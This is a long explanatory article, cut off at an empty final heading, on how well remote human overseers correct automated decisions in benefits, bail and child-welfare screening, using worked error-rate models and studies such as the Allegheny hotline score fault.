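# Remote human oversight of automated decisions and the quality of overrides

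## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision remotely?

In remote human oversight, people check automated decisions without being present with those the decisions affect. Benefit offices, courts, employers, hospitals and operators of driverless vehicles use some version of it. Software produces a score, a label or an action, and someone at a screen can accept it, change it or stop it. The law often requires such a person, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, in the hope of catching the software's mistakes.

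Much can vary within that description, as a hypothetical case shows. A woman claims housing benefit. A system compares her declared income with her bank records, finds 900 euros a month more than she declared, and rejects the claim. The rejection is wrong because the extra money is her brother's wages, which go through her account since he doesn't have one. Three people then review the rejection in turn.

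The clerk sees the word "reject" and a score of 0.91. Nothing on the screen distinguishes this claim from the correct rejections above and below it, so the clerk could reverse it only on a hunch. The caseworker opens the file and notices that a building firm pays in the same sum every month and that the money leaves two days later. That is unusual for income, so it is worth asking about. The officer interviews the claimant, who briefly explains that the money is her brother's wages and offers his payslips. The officer also notices that she came late, seems nervous and owns an expensive phone.

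All three are overseers because each has the power to accept, change or stop an automated decision. An override is an overseer's decision that departs from what the system recommended or would have done. Reversing this rejection would be a corrective override, because it replaces a wrong decision with a right one. If the money really had been hers, the same reversal would have been a harmful override. It is often hard to find out afterwards whether an override was corrective or harmful. The clerk is doing output-only review, which means seeing the system's result but not the underlying case. The officer has direct contact, which means meeting, examining or dealing in person with the people affected. The clerk and the caseworker are both remote overseers, who depend on what a screen, file or call conveys, but the caseworker has far more information.

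In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described large public agencies where, in some fields, the officials who once dealt with individual clients had disappeared, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. Human oversight puts a person back into the process, though that person may never meet the clients. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so the rate of overrides alone doesn't show whether oversight is effective.

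### Before, during and after the decision

Some agencies let no rejection go out until a person has approved it. This is the arrangement that people usually mean by a "human in the loop", but approval can amount to very different things. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use computability theory to sort such set-ups by whether, and how often, a human answer can change the result:

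- In trivial monitoring the person can let the process run or halt it, and nothing else. A clerk with a "hold" button is in this position.
- In endpoint action the machine does its part and hands over once, and the human's answer becomes the output. A caseworker who reads the recommendation and then writes the decision fits here.
- In involved interaction the work goes back and forth, and human answers along the way alter what the machine does next. An officer might enter the brother's payslips, rerun the calculation and ask the claimant about whatever discrepancy remains.

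Chiodo and colleagues expect trivial monitoring to be especially prone to fatigue, undue deference and a lack of courage to halt the process. They base this on analysis of the set-ups, not experiments, but it is plausible. Someone who reviews scores remotely will often be doing this kind of monitoring.

Monitoring a system and stepping in when needed ("human on the loop") is a different task. The system acts by itself while the overseer watches, as with a driverless car, and doing nothing counts as approval. The overseer therefore first has to notice that something needs doing.

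Review after a complaint comes later still. By then the claimant has already gone without the money, but her complaint may include facts that the system never had. Only people who object get a review, and hardly anyone complains about a benefit wrongly granted. Gaube and colleagues add a slower form, systemic oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks and recalibrate or retrain the system. Distance probably does little harm to this kind of oversight, because nobody in the interview room could see a pattern across thousands of claims either.

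### Four things inside the word "remote"

The most obvious is information. Direct contact can supply private information, meaning relevant facts that the overseer has and the system does not, such as whose wages these are. But an overseer can miss such facts at several points. Gaube and colleagues separate the availability of a cue from its detection and its interpretation, and note that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The clerk fails because the cue is not available. A caseworker in a hurry may have the bank statements but not notice the pattern, or may notice it but misinterpret it and conclude that the claimant works for a building firm.

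Moral distance is reduced concern or felt responsibility for people who are far away, unseen or known only as data. An overseer could have all the relevant facts and still not care enough to act on them. One possible cause is not seeing the person's face. Another is bureaucracy, because someone who handles a single step of a long procedure may feel that the decision belongs to nobody in particular. This can happen even to an official who works close to the people affected.

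Oversight also depends on working conditions, above all the number of cases, the time for each and the authority to depart from the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists fatigue from tedious checking and overload from voluminous output among the hazards of oversight. It also restates an old "irony of automation", that the more capable the system, the harder it becomes for a human to intervene reliably, because automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events where they matter most. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. These problems don't depend on distance, since an officer working in person would also struggle with four minutes per interview and a supervisor who frowns on reversals.

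The last component is technical limits: delay on the link, a narrow field of view and missing sound. These hardly matter when the operator is checking a bank statement, but they matter a great deal with a moving vehicle, where the operator needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next.

These components can occur separately. An interviewer on a video call 300 kilometres away hears about the brother, sees the payslips and can watch the claimant's face, so only the technical component is present, and it is mild. An official in the same building as the claimant may see only the score. A vehicle operator may have one car to watch, full authority and a strong wish to protect the passengers, but still receive the picture too late.

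Comparing remote staff with counter staff can therefore mislead. If the remote staff also handle five times as many cases, any difference in their overrides may be due to workload rather than distance.

### Following the system too readily, and too reluctantly

Automation bias means following a system's output, or taking the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction, as when the caseworker confirms the rejection even though the statements in the file contradict it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the software does not flag a medical letter in the file that entitles the claimant to a supplement, and the caseworker misses it too.

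In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Some had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them followed none.

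Naive faith in the machine does not explain this very well, since the students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Nor does lack of information: the correct readings were on the same screen. Students in a simulator are not caseworkers, but the result is a warning against assuming that an overseer who can see the evidence will use it. (The aid was also worth having. Students with it got 88.67 of the 100 events right, and those without it 83.68.)

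By this definition, the clerk who sees only the score does not suffer from automation bias, because there was no contrary evidence to neglect. The wrong rejection goes through in both cases, but training in scepticism might help the caseworker pick out bad rejections, while it would not help the clerk do so.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had fared, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for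 ten more students. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, chose it less often, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average against $1.38). Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

The participants chose one forecaster for all cases, which differs somewhat from overriding case by case. The nearest equivalent is a caseworker who finds one absurd rejection and from then on discounts the system in general. A comparison across studies showed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose judgement the algorithm threatens to replace, a group that includes experienced interviewers.

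Aversion also depends on the kind of decision. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the case did not need individual treatment. Meeting a claimant might well make an officer feel that her case does need it. That is an extrapolation, but if it is right, contact would raise the number of overrides even if the officer learned nothing useful.

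### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis under test is that remote overseers, given the same system and cases as overseers in direct contact, would make fewer corrective overrides, more harmful ones, or both.

The rival view is that contact with claimants misleads as well as informs. The officer learned about the brother, but also about the phone and the nerves, which have no bearing on entitlement and may still influence the decision. Another claimant might lie convincingly. Evidence on forecasting gives a general reason to take this view seriously. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. When a system is usually right, an overseer must pick out its errors accurately to improve on it. Suppose that 10 of 100 rejections are wrong, and that an officer reverses 20,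 including 8 of the wrong ones. The officer has corrected 8 errors but added 12, so 14 decisions are now wrong instead of 10. Upholding every rejection would have been better if a wrong payment counts as heavily as a wrong refusal, which many people would dispute.

Both could hold for different decisions. The housing claim depends on a present fact that one question can settle. Bail and hiring decisions depend on forecasts of what somebody will do later, and there an impression of the person may add more confidence than accuracy. No published experiment seems to have compared overseers with and without contact on the same algorithm and the same cases. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from comparing a score with a file, a file with an interview, or one kind of workplace with another.

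### What an overseer needs, and what distance takes away

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to sort these threats. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective in it if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The account is conceptual and does not measure how often oversight fails in each of these ways.

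Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Distance threatens this condition most directly. A clerk who sees only the system's output lacks most of this knowledge and cannot recover it by being more diligent.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the human's input by default. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, states that operators need the authority to act without fear of repercussions. For paperwork, distance does little harm to causal power, because a reversal typed in another city works as well as one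 typed at the counter, provided that the organisation honours it. A remote command to a moving vehicle, however, has no effect if it arrives too late.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of remotely supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Monotony and exhaustion weaken self-control, and distance matters only insofar as remote work tends to be monotonous or exhausting.

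To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce the risks, with due regard for the interests of others. Moral distance would weaken these intentions, for example in a reviewer who could open the file but doesn't bother. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers' motivation, and the job design that sustains it, have received too little attention. However, contact with the people affected doesn't guarantee good intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overwrites high rankings of people of colour, and meeting the applicants would hardly improve that person's overrides.

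On their account, the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So the clerk who approved the wrong rejection after seeing only a score was not responsible for it, even though the clerk's name was on the form. Organisations may still hold the clerk responsible. Chiodo and colleagues, borrowing Elish's phrase, warn that the human can become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame while the faulty system stays in use.

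## How can we tell whether an override was right?

The housing claim was easy to judge because the example stipulated whose wages they were. If the truth is known and the only options are to grant or deny, every reviewed decision has one of four outcomes:

| | The system was wrong | The system was right |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides | Error caught (corrective override) | Right decision spoiled (harmful override) |
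| Overseer accepts | Error missed | Right decision kept |

Three rates summarise the table. The error rate, p, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong decisions that the overseer overrides. The false-override rate, f, is the share of right decisions that the overseer overrides.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, scored 2,784 online workers in this way. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. On one table the figure was right, but confirming it required specialist knowledge, and only 21%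 accepted it, a false-override rate of 79%. So h and f depend on the kind of case and on what the overseer knows, and a reviewer who does well on one kind of case may do badly on another.

### When does review reduce the number of errors?

Take N decisions. Without review, pN of them are wrong. With review, the errors that remain are those the overseer missed, p(1 − h)N, plus those the overseer created, (1 − p)fN. The total falls if and only if

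p·h > (1 − p)·f

For overrides to reduce errors overall, more of them must be corrective than harmful. This means that h/f > (1 − p)/p, where h is the probability that the overseer overrides a wrong decision, f is the probability that they override a right one, and p is the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in one case out of ten, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The condition therefore becomes harder for overseers to meet as the system improves, even if they stay just as alert.

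Four of the seven scored figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were wrong, which made the test very easy. Accepting every figure would have given 43% accuracy, and the workers reached 66% to 68%. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, but with that many errors, a general readiness to answer "incorrect" raises accuracy. It might not do so with a system that is right nine times out of ten.

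Suppose a benefit system denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewer A catches 30 of the wrongful denials and wrongly grants 45 claims. Reviewer B catches 50 and wrongly grants 90.

| | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Cost if a wrongful denial counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Reviewer A | 70 | 45 | 115 | 255 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 90 | 140 | 240 |

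Having no review produces the fewest errors, and reviewer B produces the most. The ranking reverses if a wrongful denial is three times as bad as a wrongful grant. If it is k times as bad, review is worthwhile when k·p·h > (1 − p)·f. Here no review is best for k below 1.5, A is best between 1.5 and 2.25, and B is best above that. The right value of k depends on how bad it is for a family to go without rent money compared with the agency overpaying someone. Data on A and B cannot settle that, so someone has to choose k before we can say which reviewer makes better overrides.

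Reviewer A overrode 7.5% of the denials. Someone who overturned 75 denials at random would leave about 160 errors, while someone who overturned 60 wrongful denials and 15 correct ones would leave 55, yet both would have the same override rate as Reviewer A. Regulators have nevertheless used agreement as a test. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites European and British data protection guidance warning that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. That is a reasonable way to look for rubber-stamping, but a perfect overseer of a system that is wrong 1% of the time would agree with it 99% of the time.

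### Spotting errors and being willing to act

B caught more errors than A but also overrode more right decisions. The two could differ in sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, or in response bias, which is how readily someone reports an error given the evidence they perceive. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these explanations.

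One model assumes that each denial raises some suspicion in the overseer, who intervenes when it passes a threshold. Wrong denials raise more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both the share of wrong denials overridden (h) and the share of right denials overridden (f). Overriding more wrong denials without also overriding more right ones requires greater sensitivity. The standard version of the model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group and that the two curves have equal width. Sensitivity is then d′ = z(h) − z(f) and the threshold is c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations.

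Sensitivity (d′) is 1.12 for A and 1.28 for B, and the threshold (c) is 1.08 for A and 0.64 for B. B is therefore slightly better at telling wrongful denials from correct ones, but leaves more errors because B acts on weaker evidence. The model implies that if B waited for much stronger evidence, B would catch about 14 errors and spoil about 8 correct decisions, leaving 94 errors. That is the lowest total possible at B's sensitivity, and barely better than no review. But if wrongful denials count three times as much as other errors, B's current threshold is already close to the best one.

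The threshold can move without anyone getting better or worse at the task. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors and spoiled fewer right answers. Their accuracy was 68% against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the regression analysis. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy, or on agreement with the system, fail to reveal shifts of this kind. (Terms vary between papers, too. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice, so a high hit rate there goes with a low f here.)

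The distinction between sensitivity and threshold matters for distance because the components of remoteness could affect them differently. Missing information lowers sensitivity. Moral distance might raise the threshold, so that a reviewer lets doubtful denials stand, or it might lower sensitivity if the reviewer stops looking closely. Sympathy after an interview could lower the threshold and produce more overrides of right and wrong denials alike. A researcher who counted only overrides, or only errors caught, would then judge the interviewing officer more vigilant than a remote colleague.

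Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a system asks 30% of foreign-born claimants for extra documents and 10% of everyone else. Under one standard the gap is an error, while under another it is acceptable if it matches a real difference in how often paperwork is missing. Two overseers using different standards could therefore disagree about the same request even if neither has missed anything.

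### When nobody learns the outcome

In the cases discussed so far, somebody knew which decisions were wrong, but often nobody does. If a judge detains a defendant whom a risk tool would have released, no one will know whether that defendant would have come to court. This is the selective labels problem, in which people can see the outcome only of the option they chose. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses bail as its example, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same gap at child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is visible only if staff screen a report in.

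Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, and detains the other 20. Those 20 detentions are the overrides. If the only aim is to prevent missed court dates, anywhere from none to all of them could be corrective.

A common solution is to assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If all 100 look alike on paper, 15% of the 20 would have missed court, which makes 3 detentions corrective and 17 harmful. But the judge may have detained these 20 because of something the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem and, for some ways of counting losses, gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. If what the judge noticed was real, the 20 were riskier than they looked on paper, and the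 assumption underestimates how many of the detentions were corrective. Overseers in direct contact are the most likely to have such information, so a comparison that relies on the assumption could be biased against them. There may also be no similar released defendants to compare with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people are so easy for humans to classify that they never appear in the data with a known outcome.

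Benefit claims are easier to check, because the question of who earned the wages already has an answer. An agency could reinvestigate a random sample of the denials that its reviewers upheld, but no equivalent check is possible for bail.

A different bias arises when harder cases go to one kind of overseer. Suppose that remote reviewers and interviewers are equally good, each overturning 50% of wrong denials and 5% of correct ones, but that an agency sends 1,000 routine denials to the reviewers and 1,000 complicated ones to the interviewers. If 4% of the routine denials are wrong, the reviewers correct 20 errors and create 48. If 20% of the complicated denials are wrong, the interviewers correct 100 errors and create 40. Solely because of the difference in cases, only 29% of the remote reviewers' overrides correct an error, compared with 71% of the interviewers'.

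### An experiment that would isolate distance

To avoid these problems, a researcher could take several thousand decisions by one system and have investigators establish the truth about each. Overseers with the same training, workload, time and authority would then receive cases at random in one of four forms: the system's output alone, the output and file, the output and file with a video call, or the output and file with an in-person meeting. Comparing results for the first two forms would show what the file adds, and comparing the last two would show what physical presence adds. The effect of adding a video call would be harder to interpret, because a call provides both new facts and personal contact. To help separate the two, a fifth group could read transcripts of the calls, which would give them most of the facts without the contact.

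The researcher would report h and f for each group, and the total cost under several values of k. The rate of planted errors would have to be realistic, since overseers who encountered one in half their cases would probably become suspicious of everything.

Such an experiment would need many interviews. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in h from 30% to 40%, each group would need roughly 350 wrong decisions, or about 3,500 cases if the system is wrong 10% of the time. The overseers' decisions also couldn't take effect, since nobody should lose housing benefit because an experiment assigned them to a clerk who saw only a score. But overseers who know their decisions have no effect may not feel the responsibility that moral distance is supposed to weaken.

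### A human monitor who lowered accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, randomised whether people could intervene at all. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of American high-school students in a maths test from nine facts about each, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. Participants knew that both sources' recommendations were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had picked human recommendations within two percentiles of the model's. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

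Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not adjust its recommendations and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But the option to adjust made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average miss of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping was not the cause. They targeted their changes poorly, adjusting 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the more accurate ones. When they did adjust a very inaccurate recommendation, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3.

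Sele and Chugunova rightly conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but it is hard to see how they could have succeeded. They had the same nine facts as the model, whose largest errors were presumably on students whose facts were misleading. The monitors had no other information and no feedback during the task, so most of their adjustments could only add noise. The result is therefore a reason to doubt reviewers who have only the system's information, but it is much weaker evidence about an officer who can ask the claimant a question. Sele and Chugunova also note that the accuracy of adjustments may depend on the monitor's expertise and information.

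The gain in uptake might also be worth the small loss of accuracy when the algorithm is better than the human alternative. This experiment could not show that because its two sources were designed to be equally good.

### Can people do what oversight policies ask of them?

Green thinks people generally can't judge when to override an algorithm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and seven demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people have this ability, contrary to the evidence. People follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, and judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explanations of an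 algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

In the terms used above, Green's claim that people "typically override algorithms in detrimental ways" means that p·h is usually smaller than (1 − p)·f. Some of his evidence doesn't bear on this. Automation bias lowers h, but an overseer who catches 5 errors out of 100 and spoils nothing still leaves fewer errors than no overseer, though perhaps too few to justify the salary. For review to do harm, f has to be high enough, so the evidence on judges matters more. But selective labels make it hard to know how many of those detentions were mistakes, and a judge who fears a violent crime more than an unnecessary detention is using a different k from the tool's designers. (Green also cites evidence that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants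 with the same score. That is a serious objection, and a count of total errors would miss it.)

The condition also makes a blanket verdict on oversight unlikely to hold. Reviewer A, with h at 30% and f at 5%, makes decisions worse when the system is wrong 10% of the time and better when it is wrong 20% of the time. Overseers who have information the system lacks could have a much higher h, and Green acknowledges a field study of child-protection screening in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. His argument is strongest for accurate systems whose overseers have no additional information.

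For inaccurate systems, he replies instead that an agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He worries that the promise of human review makes bad systems acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to front-line staff. The condition can't capture this, because it compares the same system with and without review. Suppose an agency would insist on a 10% error rate for a system without review, but accepts 20% because Reviewer A will check the decisions. Out of 1,000 denials, 200 are now wrong. A corrects 60 of these but wrongly reverses 40 correct ones. Review therefore reduces the errors to 180, but the better system would have made only 100 without review.

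Green would therefore require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify in writing both the algorithm and the proposed human oversight, to provide evidence that the oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval. The benefit agency's evidence would have to include h and f for its own reviewers, measured on its own cases and with the information the reviewers would have on their screens.

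## What can an overseer miss who sees only the system's output?

The information on reviewers' screens limits how good h and f can be, however careful the reviewers are. Suppose the scores in the housing example are well calibrated, so that 91% of the claims that score 0.91, as the woman's did, should be rejected. The other 9% are rejected by mistake, but the clerk can't tell them apart from the rest, so h and f are equal among claims with the same score. If the clerk reverses 100 of these rejections, however the clerk chooses them, about 9 of the reversals will be corrective and 91 harmful.

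The clerk can do somewhat better by concentrating on low scores, where mistakes are more common. Suppose the system rejects every claim that scores above 0.5, and that out of 1,000 rejections, 800 score 0.91 and 200 score 0.55. About 72 of the first group and 90 of the second are then wrong. Reversing all 200 low-scoring rejections gives an h of 56% and an f of 13%, which makes the clerk look fairly discerning, but it corrects 90 errors and creates 110. The reversals are still worth making if a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful grant. However, a clerk who sees only the score can do no more than move the cut-off, and the agency could have got the same result by raising it from 0.5 to 0.75, without paying a clerk.

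A clerk might also know something about the system, for example that last night's import of bank records failed. That is a good reason to stop a whole batch of rejections, or to send them to someone who can open the files, but it doesn't show which rejections are wrong.

### Broken legs and Bayes' rule

An overseer needs information that the system lacks in order to correct individual decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl, an early advocate of statistical prediction, gave the best-known example. A formula might predict with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

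Most facts are less decisive than that, and Bayes' rule shows how far each one should move an overseer. The strength of a fact is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is in cases that turn out badly than in cases that don't. Suppose a tool at a child-protection hotline puts the risk of serious harm to a child at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The caller then mentions something that is 16 times as common where serious harm follows as in other cases with the same score. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

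1/4 × 16 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so a report that the tool would have closed now clearly needs a visit.

A previous stay in foster care may also be far more common among children who come to harm, but if the tool has already used it, the 20% includes it. Among children with the same score, it may give the overseer no further information. Someone who raises the risk to 80% because of it has counted the same fact twice.

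Suppose 1,000 reports all score 20%, so that 200 of the children will come to harm, and the tool would close every report. The telling fact turns up in 32% of the harmful cases and 2% of the others, or 64 and 16 reports. A screener who investigates those 80 reports has an h of 32% and an f of 2%. Their ratio is 16, the same as the likelihood ratio of the fact, so the condition from the previous section, that h/f must exceed (1 − p)/p, is Bayes' rule in another form. The fact has to be strong enough to outweigh the odds that the system is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 here, so the fact is strong enough, and the number of errors falls from 200 to 152. But 136 children still come to harm without a visit, because nothing on the call distinguished them from the others.

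Meehl's example can lead an overseer to treat any odd detail as a broken leg. Suppose the screener investigates whenever the caller sounds frightened, and that callers sound frightened in 30% of the harmful cases and 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the risk from 20% to only 27%. The screener would send investigators to 60 children who need them and 160 who don't. An agency might accept that because missing an abused child is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, but it would be lowering its threshold for investigation on the basis of little new information.

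Explaining the score seldom helps with this, because the explanation comes from the same inputs. In the housing case, a clerk who read "undeclared income of 900 euros a month" would learn why the system rejected the claim but not whose money it was. An explanation can expose a wrong input if the overseer has something to compare it with.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced an early natural experiment on overseers who had something to compare with the system's output. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 for staff who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool uses county records, such as past child-welfare cases, arrests and use of public services, to estimate how likely each child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. Staff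 see a single score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report.

The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so staff had seen some wrong scores, though most were only slightly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Removing reports on which staff had no choice left 11,802 referrals (the county's term for reports about one or more children).

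Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen flagged as mandatory, but 57% of those where the fault had caused the flag. The difference was larger in the middle of the scale. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Staff who saw only the displayed score could not have produced this pattern.

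The staff took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but among cases that the corrected scores would flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They were less good at spotting overestimates. Except at the top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference between overestimated cases and correctly scored ones. In a follow-up that shares the first paper's title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used regression analysis and found a slight automation bias where the tool showed the mandatory flag. Staff had to go to a supervisor to close such a case, so this bias is unsurprising.

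In this study, overrides are judged against the corrected score, which is still only a prediction, and that choice greatly affects how good they look. Staff closed 43% of the wrongly flagged cases, but also about 29% of the cases that deserved a flag. If the corrected score were always right, these figures would be h and f, and overriding flags would reduce errors only if more than about 40% of the flags were wrong. But a family can have a correctly calculated high score and still not need a visit, for instance because the agency investigated the same complaint last month. Some of the closures in that 29% were probably good decisions, but the study can't show how many.

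De-Arteaga and colleagues provide one check that doesn't rely on the score, which is whether the agency decided to offer the family services after an investigation. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore seem to have reached families with greater needs. However, the decision to offer services is another judgement by the same agency, and nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the cases that staff closed.

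It is also unclear whether staff noticed that anything was wrong. They had the call and could look up the records, including the correct values for entries the tool had received as zeros. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, later watched them at work and found that caseworkers gathered the information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Someone who works in that order will often resist a wrong score without identifying it as wrong. This is a good safeguard, but it depends on people who can reach a judgement unaided. The staff in 2016 had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

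They also wonder what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. Staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the tidy summary, stopped opening the original records and missed more underestimates. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the tool showed everyone a score without an explanation.

### Which overrides used private information?

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors at the hotline in July 2021. One caseworker had a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool recommended closing the report, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had already made a similar one. Staff complained that the score took too little account of what the caller had alleged. The allegation therefore counts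 as private information here, and the caseworker could learn it without leaving the office.

Another report had the maximum score of 20. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation and wanted to close the case. This was a reason to override the score even though the prediction may well have been accurate. Conversely, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* analyses data from the same kind of hotline and presents evidence that staff treat some cases as high-risk although a model trained to predict foster care does not. A visit might help a family with a history of drug abuse even if nobody would ever remove the children.

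A blog post by GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a different sort of disagreement from the same fieldwork. A worker read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, reasoning that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present. Criminal history was one of the tool's inputs, so the worker had no fact that the tool lacked. If old convictions predict little, a well-fitted model should already give them little weight. The worker was reweighting known facts by intuition, as the monitors did when they adjusted forecasts in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, and statistical models usually weigh known facts better than people do.

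The worker may still have been right, because the data can be misleading in ways that better fitting won't correct. Five caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that the records reflected racial bias in who gets reported. A tool that predicts further reports will reproduce such a bias and still look accurate. Knowing this helps an overseer understand the system as a whole, but the overseer needs details about a particular family to tell whether that family's score is too high.

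### The dispute about racial gaps

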